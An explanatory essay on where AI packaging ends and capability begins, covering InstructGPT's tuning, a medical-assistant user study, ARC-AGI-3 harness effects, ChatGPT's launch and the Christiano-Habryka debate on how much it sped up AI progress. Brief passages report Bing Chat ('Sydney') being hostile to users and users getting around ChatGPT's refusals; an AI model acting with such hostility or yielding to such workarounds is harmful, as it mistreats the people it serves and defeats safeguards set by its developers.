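OpenAI later tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to produce answers that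 the second model rated highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The contractors preferred answers from a tuned InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had that prompt. Two of the researchers had competed to write the prompt, spending an hour each, so the 71% figure measures InstructGPT against what a skilled person could get from the old model. For most users, the figure would have been closer to 85%.

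Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a whole day.) Tuning the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the imitation stage and 60 for the reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. These figures don't include the contractors' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, tuning improved helpfulness more than making the models a hundred times larger did.

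It is harder to say whether InstructGPT could do anything new. Tuning at first lowered its scores on several academic benchmarks, including translation from French, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the tuning. GPT-3 could do some of the same tasks, but less reliably. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it sometimes produced multiple-choice options, but it answered the question in about half of its attempts. But InstructGPT improved at more than following instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, its answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

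### Medical models that did not help their users

A model that follows instructions well can still be unhelpful if users leave out necessary information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden, terrible headache, and agreed on the best of five responses to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could be relevant.

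Each participant received up to two scenarios and had to choose a response and name the conditions behind it. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

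The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition on its own and while talking to a participant.

| Model | Alone | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models did much worse still, naming a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

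So about 26 percentage points were lost because the models' replies didn't include a relevant condition, and at least 34 more because people didn't use the information the models gave them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also typically suggested two or more conditions, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

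The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard, and scores on medical exam questions were also poor predictors. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, compared the testing such systems need to clinical trials for new medicines.

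The experiment took place in autumn 2024 and the participants imagined their symptoms, so the results may not hold for today's models or for people who are actually ill. But the models scored so well at naming conditions on their own that they had little room to improve. A product that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, could probably have helped these participants more than a model with greater medical knowledge.

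### How surrounding software raises a score

Agents depend even more on their packaging, because software called a harness controls what the model sees at every step. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trial and error, and the score reflects how many actions the player needs compared with people.

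In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of that record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, a method known as compaction. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens.

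ARC Prize defended its harness on the grounds that comparisons are fair only if every model uses the same setup, without settings specific to its provider, as The Decoder reported. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, though, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games it keeps from the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, with the costs rounded to the nearest $100:

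| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At every level of effort, the adapted harness gave a higher score for less money than the standard one. Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapted harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. On games it solved with both harnesses, the adapted one was about 3.7 times as fast.

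In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Since September the standard score had risen by almost eight points, while the adapted score had risen by only a twentieth of a point because it was already near 100%. The standard harness was therefore better for comparing the two models, even though it greatly understated what customers could get from either.

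The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the gap between Astra's September scores to the harness, but its headline overstates the harness's role in the 99.9% score. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same settings, though on a different set of games. Astra was a far stronger player, but much of its strength didn't show with the standard harness. Extra software doesn't always help. ARC Prize found that one of the winning entries in an ARC-AGI-3 contest had its best run with all of the extra software switched off.

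The adapted harness brought the test closer to the product but gave most customers nothing new, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may mean little to ordinary users. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. People who knew how to set up a task could still get a lot from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

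### Packaging measured in training compute

An improvement of 20 points on a puzzle test is hard to compare with a rise in how often people prefer a model's answers. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well after an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute *C*′, then

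compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 at arithmetic and factual questions, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, tool use therefore helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues are minimums like this one, because the team relied on published comparisons and did not train any models.

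| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | Unchanged |
| Telling the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
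| InstructGPT's tuning | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | Unchanged |

Any additional training usually cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve an existing model than to train a new one.

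The unit can mislead if people read it as a measure of general progress, because more training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, while most of these enhancements help with particular tasks. InstructGPT's tuning improved instruction following as much as thousands of times more compute would have, but it didn't raise scores on many of the language benchmarks. The running costs in the last column also matter. Toolformer raised the score at the same running cost, so users could get more from a fixed budget. The trained checker made each answer 200 times as expensive, and a buyer with that much to spend might have done better with a larger model.

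These estimates are for models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built some of the techniques into the models. Reasoning models, for instance, work step by step without being prompted to.

### Where packaging ends and capability begins

That history supports the objection that tuning and tools are capability work rather than packaging. If a company had raised its score by training with twenty times the compute, people would call the result a more capable model. It seems odd to call the same gain packaging because the company achieved it by giving the model a calculator. Anthropic's broad 2023 definition of capabilities research would cover much of what Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

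Whether the developer changed the model's weights doesn't reliably separate better packaging from new capability. InstructGPT's tuning changed the weights but mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Adding a search tool can let a model answer questions about events after its training, even if its weights stay the same. No prompt could have done that unless the user looked up the answer first.

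A better test is how much skill a user would need to get the same result without the new release. The highest score anyone can get, *F*(*p*, *t*), depends on the price *p* and the waiting time *t*. One can add a third variable, *s*, the hours of expert effort a user can put into making the model work. Pure packaging raises *F* when *s* is small but leaves it unchanged when *s* is large, because experts could already get the same result. If a release raises *F* no matter how large *s* is, it has added a capability.

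By this measure InstructGPT was mostly packaging, but not entirely. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when users put no effort into the prompt. After two experts each spent an hour improving GPT-3's prompt, that fell to 71%, still well above the 50% that would mean the two models were equally good. It is unclear whether more work on the prompt would have closed the gap.

The measure has no threshold for how many hours count as large. A developer who had read OpenAI's advice could turn on the two ARC-AGI-3 settings in an afternoon, so few people would call that a new capability. Suppose ten engineers work for two years on software that lets an existing model run a chemistry laboratory. Anyone with the same model could in principle have built it, but nobody had. The absolute capability frontier covers the hardest tasks that any existing AI *system* can do, and a system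 includes its software. The chemistry software would therefore advance that frontier with no change to the model.

Models also now write some of this software themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it built tools for each game, including one to find a path through a maze and another to predict where the guards would walk. A user with no expertise benefits from software that once took an expert to write. As models get better at this, more of what used to be packaging becomes part of the model's ability.

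Outsiders often can't separate the effect of a model from that of its harness, because companies release them together. OpenAI updated the Codex harness on the day it introduced Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model and harness together completed website tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product, but this figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, has defended that work against the charge that it brought dangerous AI closer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he accepts that tuning makes AI more useful, but argues that it doesn't appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. He also thinks that simple imitation of good answers works nearly as well, so holding back RLHF would have achieved little. It might also have done harm by creating an overhang,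 in which people underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly when they learn what it can do. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI, citing ChatGPT. Christiano answered that ChatGPT's interface and easy access had mattered more than RLHF.

Christiano's argument is fairly convincing for the kind of tuning that produced InstructGPT, which mainly helped people use abilities GPT-3 already had. It is weaker for tools and agent software, which can increase a specific danger without making any model more capable in general. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the tools behind the attacks of autumn 2026 had no new capability but still helped attackers. Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals.

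### Old parts in a new arrangement

A new arrangement of familiar parts can matter as much as a new part. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) called this kind of change "architectural innovation" and studied it in machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In the early 1970s Kasper Instruments was a successful maker of machines that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. The next generation used much the same parts but held the mask a tiny distance from the wafer, so its accuracy depended on how the parts worked together. Kasper treated the new design as a small change to its old one. When Canon brought out a better version, Kasper's engineers dismissed it as a copy of their own machine, and Canon took most of the market.

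Henderson and Clark argued that established firms organise their teams around the parts of a product and stop paying attention to how the parts fit together. An AI company that judges its rivals by their underlying models could make the same mistake.

Manus, an agent that a startup launched in March 2025, is a good example of innovation in packaging. One of its founders said it ran on Anthropic's Claude and tuned versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Manus gave the model its own cloud computer, with a web browser and other tools. A user could ask for a market report, close the laptop and come back later for the finished document. By December 2025 the company said its revenue had passed $100 million a year. Publicity and the tuning of Qwen helped, but the model alone can't explain the success, because any competitor could have bought access to Claude.

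Strands Agents, which offers open-source software for building agents, reported an even larger effect. It ran Claude Opus 5 in its own harness and got 99.95% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where the model's official score was 30.16%. That would put a model from July level with OpenAI's flagship from September. But Strands Agents ran the test itself and had a product to promote. Also, a score on the public games would not be comparable with an official score on hidden ones.

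The analogy with Kasper is limited because Canon did not have to buy its most important part from Kasper, whereas a startup that builds on someone else's model depends on a supplier that can copy its ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their own agents and can train their next models to work well in their own harnesses.

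## ChatGPT: what was new, what was not, and the race that followed

Manus depended on another company's model, but OpenAI owned both ChatGPT and the model behind it. When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, OpenAI had already been selling programmers access to closely related models for months, and hardly anyone outside the software industry had paid attention. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

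### A chatbot that OpenAI nearly did not release

ChatGPT's model came from the GPT-3.5 series, an updated version of GPT-3, and finished its basic training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022). Programmers could already buy access to GPT-3.5 models through the API. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the idea of a chat window to WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a model searched the internet and wrote answers. The team connected a similar interface to GPT-3.5.

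Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected much from ChatGPT. The company had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, to almost no response. About 50 friends and relatives of the staff tried the prototype, and roughly one in ten used it every day. In the autumn OpenAI shelved the chatbot to work on more specialised tools. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

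OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out, according to a New York Times article republished by the Khaleej Times. In mid-November 2022, the company changed its mind. Some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. They also thought that releasing an older model to the public would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. Employees learned that they had two weeks, and they finished a day early.

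The people who spoke to The Verge gave a slightly different account, in which John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had the deciding vote and agreed with Sam Altman that people should get to use AI soon. Both motives may have played a part. The fear of rivals matters more here, because if it was justified, the public would soon have had a similar chatbot anyway.

OpenAI did not treat the release as a new risk. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, said GPT-3.5 was already available and also produced all the unwanted outputs that testers found in ChatGPT. Schulman said the team thought ChatGPT should be ready to release as long as it was more factual and safer than models already available. These comparisons cover what the model could do but not how many people would use it. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't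 notice the launch. The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week.

### How many people came

Counts of ChatGPT's early users differ about threefold. Two people with inside knowledge told the New York Times that it had more than 30 million users after two months, and about 5 million visits a day. The bank UBS, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and about 13 million visitors a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the lower figure much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. The daily figures differ by nearly as much as the totals, so the gap probably comes from the data rather than from different definitions of "user".

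The higher figure became famous, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* repeats it. Even the lower figure was remarkable, since Instagram took almost a year to reach 10 million users.

The growth also lasted. By July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Adoption was growing faster in lower-income countries, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Programming, which the API had served from the beginning, made up a relatively small share of use. So most use of ChatGPT was probably not work that earlier API customers had already been doing in another form.

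### The makers' account

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on the chatbot. Schulman said that ChatGPT's "raw technical capabilities, as assessed by standard benchmarks" did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously" and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

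OpenAI's staff had some reason to play the model down, since Altman worried that too much excitement would provoke regulators. But AI companies are rarely this modest about their own products. Researchers could also check the staff's account by comparing the several versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold.

The versions differed mainly in their second stage of training. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers. For text-davinci-003, it added RLHF, the training on human rankings it had used for InstructGPT. It trained ChatGPT's model with RLHF too, but also on conversations. People wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue.

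The basic models had been available for most of a year, but text-davinci-003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT, which weakens Leike's point about timing. For anyone who wasn't watching the API that week, better tuning and a better interface arrived together.

### What the dialogue training added

In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested six models on 21 sets of language-understanding questions, such as judging whether a review was favourable or labelling parts of speech. The chat model that developers could buy by March 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo, did about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three. On one set of laptop reviews, when given no worked examples, text-davinci-002 was right 86.4% of the time, text-davinci-003 83.8% and the chat model 85.6%. The researchers concluded that RLHF made answers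 more human-like without directly making the models better at these tasks.

That fits what Schulman said. But labelling parts of speech is not what people wanted from ChatGPT, and a test with one right answer can't show whether a reply is helpful. In two other studies, people chose the answers they preferred.

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), crowdworkers compared answers to 805 instructions and preferred ChatGPT to text-davinci-003 only 52.9% of the time. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and people tended to favour longer ones. In a related test without that limit, in which AI models judged the answers instead of people, ChatGPT won 89% of the time. Length may therefore explain some of ChatGPT's appeal, and OpenAI listed wordiness among the model's faults at launch. The crowdworkers' judgments were not very reliable, though. They also preferred a small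 7-billion-parameter model to text-davinci-003, by a slightly wider margin than ChatGPT's, which surprised the researchers.

*Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content* (Ji, Gong and colleagues, 2023) found a much bigger difference than *AlpacaFarm* did. At a Chinese company, 129 of the researchers' colleagues ranked five models' answers to 3,000 prompts in Chinese, with three people judging each prompt. They ranked ChatGPT best and text-davinci-003 far below it. The two papers' results could differ because of the language, the length of the answers or the kinds of prompt.

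All three studies looked at answers to single prompts, so none measured back-and-forth conversation, which dialogue training was meant to improve. Schulman said users could get what they wanted by going back and forth, and Liam Fedus, another member of the team, said the conversational data had "a big positive impact". That is plausible, but ChatGPT was not very good at conversation at first. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked.

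The makers' claim is true of benchmark performance. But more than the interface was new, because people also preferred the answers, though nobody has established by how much.

### Free at the point of use

ChatGPT did not raise the absolute capability frontier, but it changed what someone with no money and no programming skill could get from AI. The best score available for free probably rose a great deal on launch day, at least for writing and general questions.

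OpenAI paid for the free access to ChatGPT. Altman said the average conversation cost "single-digit cents" in computing. At 5 million visits a day, with one conversation each at 5 cents, the bill would have been about $1.75 million a week. The gain from free access at launch was therefore partly a subsidy, like the price cuts funded by investors. The change was larger for developers a few months later, when the chat model's API launched at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price with roughly equal benchmark scores. That is an advance in price-performance by most definitions. Ye and colleagues suspected that the chat model was smaller.

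The public responded more to the free chat window than to the later API price. When Leike was asked what caused the response, he answered "we don't know".

### Google and Microsoft respond

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, according to Grant and Metz in the New York Times in December 2022. Google researchers had also invented the core technology behind OpenAI's model. But the company earned more than 80% of its revenue from advertising, and people who get a complete answer have little reason to click on an ad. It also worried about its reputation. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) recounts that about four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, a Google vice president told the Associated Press that letting people mass-produce text without controls would not be responsible.

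After ChatGPT's launch, Google's management declared a "code red", according to Grant and Metz. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams from research, safety and other departments to work on new AI products. Search Engine Journal reported that Pichai later denied issuing a code red himself but acknowledged that others had probably sent emails announcing one. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google had ordered generative AI to be added within months to every service with more than a billion users.

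Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Bard first ran on a small model. Pichai compared it to a "souped-up Civic" racing against sports cars, and within weeks Google switched it to more capable models that it already had, according to The Decoder. In the first months of the race, Google was therefore largely releasing abilities it had been keeping to itself.

Microsoft responded by putting more money into new capability. In January 2023 it announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion. It had previously invested $1 billion in 2019 and an additional sum in 2021. Microsoft (2023) also promised to spend more on specialised supercomputers for OpenAI's research. It then launched Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on what OpenAI called one of its next-generation models, so customers soon got a stronger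 model as well as a new interface.

Other companies joined the race. The Chinese search company Baidu prepared to release a chatbot in March, and Anthropic, which had not released the first Claude, was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. Amodei said Anthropic had not caused this acceleration.

Three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared a code red of his own and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans because Google's Gemini 3 was threatening ChatGPT, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

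### What would have happened without it

GPT-4 is the clearest example of a later development wrongly credited to ChatGPT. It was nearly ready before anyone decided to release ChatGPT, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, within the period it had planned. Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider.

Google would also have released a chatbot eventually. In 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" it would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line". He had an interest in saying so, because it makes Google look careful rather than slow. In 2026 he again argued that Google had held back because LaMDA was unreliable, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Still, Google already had LaMDA, and it could hardly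 have ignored GPT-4.

Microsoft's investment is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. The company had already invested in OpenAI twice and supplied its computing power, so a third round was likely at some point. ChatGPT may have affected the round's size or timing, but neither company's announcement shows whether it did.

ChatGPT most clearly changed when executives, investors and the public began to take language models seriously. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT brought that date forward by about 15 weeks. But without ChatGPT, the response to GPT-4 might have been slower. OpenAI's earlier models had impressed only specialists, and Bard, Bing Chat and GPT-4's chat window all entered a market that ChatGPT had already created.

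### Ten billion dollars, or a few weeks

In January 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to quantify these effects in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. He attributed most of that to RLHF, which Christiano had helped develop.

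Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT mattered because people badly underestimated language models, and that this gap "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out. He could understand calling the release a destructive decision, but not counting the whole amount as money that would otherwise never have been spent.

Much of the disagreement was about the size of total AI investment. Habryka counted everything, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally, and guessed that the total for 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. He reasoned that the total varies by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on which products succeed. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed modest for the most successful AI product in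 years.

Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with the restated claim that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2% to 5%. The two then estimated how much sooner it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human intellect.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AI investment | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% ($10 billion) |
| Effect of these dollars compared with other AI money | No extra weight | 3 to 5 times as much |
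| Time gained from investment alone | 1 to 2 weeks, or under a week if the increase lasts one year | Not given separately |
| Time gained from everything | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

If progress were proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more money for a year would produce 1.0 to 2.6 weeks of extra progress. Christiano's figure for a single year is lower, presumably because doubling a budget rarely doubles the results.

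Habryka's higher estimate comes mainly from the second row. He thought much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and so would speed it up more than the average AI dollar. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. To reach 8 to 16 weeks, Habryka added a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between the big companies much worse. He called the multiplier a guess with huge uncertainty.

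Another commenter thought the totals were inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. A smaller total lowers Habryka's dollar figure for the extra investment but not the estimate, in weeks, of the effect on AGI. Habryka's method assigns ChatGPT 8% to 20% of a quarter of the total, so the increase is between 2% and 5% whatever the total is. The effect would be several times larger if the extra investment were still $10 billion, which is 20% of $50 billion, but the method would no longer give that figure.

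### The quarrel over causes

The two men also disagreed about how to divide credit. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT were credited with $10 billion, and GPT-3, OpenAI's founding, Google's decisions and every other important factor with similar sums, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. A commenter replied that such a total need not be a mistake. If two founders start a company that neither would have started alone, its whole value depends on each of them, so their effects add up to twice that value.

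Christiano withdrew part of his objection, since a $10 billion effect was possible after all. The squares of independent effects add up, so a hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion.

His argument about replacement still holds after this correction. He suggested asking how much spending was brought forward, and by how long. Suppose ChatGPT caused companies to spend an extra $10 billion a year, but GPT-4 would have started the same spending 15 weeks later. ChatGPT then added only about $2.9 billion in total. Habryka's figure is right only if a good part of the money would otherwise have come much later or not at all.

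They also disagreed about RLHF. Christiano thought imitation would have worked nearly as well. Habryka doubted this, arguing that RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot from making the embarrassing remarks that had ruined earlier ones. They soon argued over Bing Chat, which was often hostile to users and became known by its internal name, Sydney. One outside expert guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF. Habryka took this behavior as evidence that RLHF separates a product that can be sold from one that can't. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that even older models trained without RLHF did not.

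This matters more for Christiano's responsibility than for ChatGPT's overall effect, because the chatbot's release set off the race whichever kind of training made it presentable.

### Against later figures

Habryka raised his figure for ChatGPT's impact by half in response to UBS's February 2023 estimate that it had 100 million users. If Willison is right about Similarweb's data, the actual number was about 30 million, which was still far more than OpenAI had expected.

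A lot of money did come in, and Microsoft's deal alone was as large as Habryka's original estimate. By late 2024 OpenAI was worth about $150 billion and ChatGPT had revenue of $4 billion, according to The Verge. A year later OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in annual revenue from ChatGPT. These figures show that a chatbot could be an enormous business, but we can't tell from them how much of that business OpenAI would have lost by waiting for GPT-4.

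The evidence from investment across the industry is more mixed. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2024, private investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion in 2023 to $25.2 billion, roughly eight times the previous year's figure. Habryka's estimate would be a little under half of that increase. But private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly in the same year. Investors seem to have moved money from other kinds of AI to generative AI, which ChatGPT had made famous. This supports Habryka's claim that the new money was aimed more directly at advanced models, but counts against his claim that the total grew. The index doesn't cover internal spending at Google and Microsoft, where he expected most of the increase.

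Training compute data can't show whether ChatGPT sped up progress by 1 to 4 weeks or by 8 to 16. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the growth began long before ChatGPT. At 4.5-fold a year, if the whole trend had come 1 to 4 weeks earlier, the computation used at any given date would be 3% to 12% higher. If it had come 8 to 16 weeks earlier, the increase would be 26% to 59%. Leading models released in the same year can differ by much more than that.

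Christiano's range looks somewhat more likely for the direct effect of releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 instead of with GPT-4. OpenAI's plans and the unreleased chatbots at Google and Anthropic suggest that the same discovery would have come within a few months anyway. Delaying public interest by 15 weeks would also not have delayed AGI by the full 15 weeks, because the research already under way would have continued. Habryka's estimate is more plausible for the combined effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or for the effect of deciding to turn language models into consumer products at all.

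### Attention from the public and from governments

ChatGPT made people notice AI's faults along with its abilities. Schools, including New York City's, banned it to prevent cheating. Users found ways around its refusals, and OpenAI added the ones that worked to its training data. Agarwal said that going viral had made problems the company already knew about "really bubble up and become critical". A small release to trusted testers would have revealed fewer problems.

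Altman saw the political side at once. He told staff not to boast about growth and had Brockman delete a post announcing 2 million users. Early in 2023 he flew to Washington to explain ChatGPT to lawmakers.

Commenters on Christiano's post also disagreed about whether the attention would help or hinder regulation. Habryka feared that regulating AI would be much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to it, and he considered the two companies less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. Another commenter thought regulation might instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and a run of startling products might make voters want such rules too.

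Later events partly support both sides. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later that year the US president issued an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. All of this probably would not have happened so soon if language models had remained a tool for programmers. But nobody paused training in response to the letter. It is also uncertain how much of the concern came from the chatbot and how much from GPT-4, just as it is for the investment.

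At OpenAI, the small team behind a "low-key research preview" grew into the centre of a company of about 2,000 people. Leike, who had told Heaven that ChatGPT still failed a lot, left for Anthropic in 2024 and wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

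## Whether popular and cheap products speed up later capability

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how many weeks sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT, but both accepted that a product with no new capability can bring later capabilities forward. The argument has four premises:

- A popular or cheap product brings its developer revenue and investment.
- The developer spends much of that money on chips and researchers for its next models.
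- Rivals respond by spending more or releasing sooner.
- The extra chips, researchers and urgency raise the absolute capability frontier earlier than it would otherwise have risen.

There is also a more direct route, in which a cheaper or faster model helps its developer's own researchers build the next one.

### From revenue to chips

Successful AI developers have bought far more computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some of this computing power serves customers rather than training models, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic sought more because demand for its models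 was growing rapidly.

Revenue grew even faster. Once each company reached $1 billion a year, OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, although Epoch AI found that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold after July 2025. At first, investors paid for much of the expansion. According to figures Epoch AI took from news reports, Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, so customers would have covered less than half of its costs. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic had positive cash flow. OpenAI has relied more on investors. SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion when its revenue was $2 billion a month, equal to about five years of sales at that rate.

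Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a feedback loop in which revenue pays for compute, which sustains growth. He found that the leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

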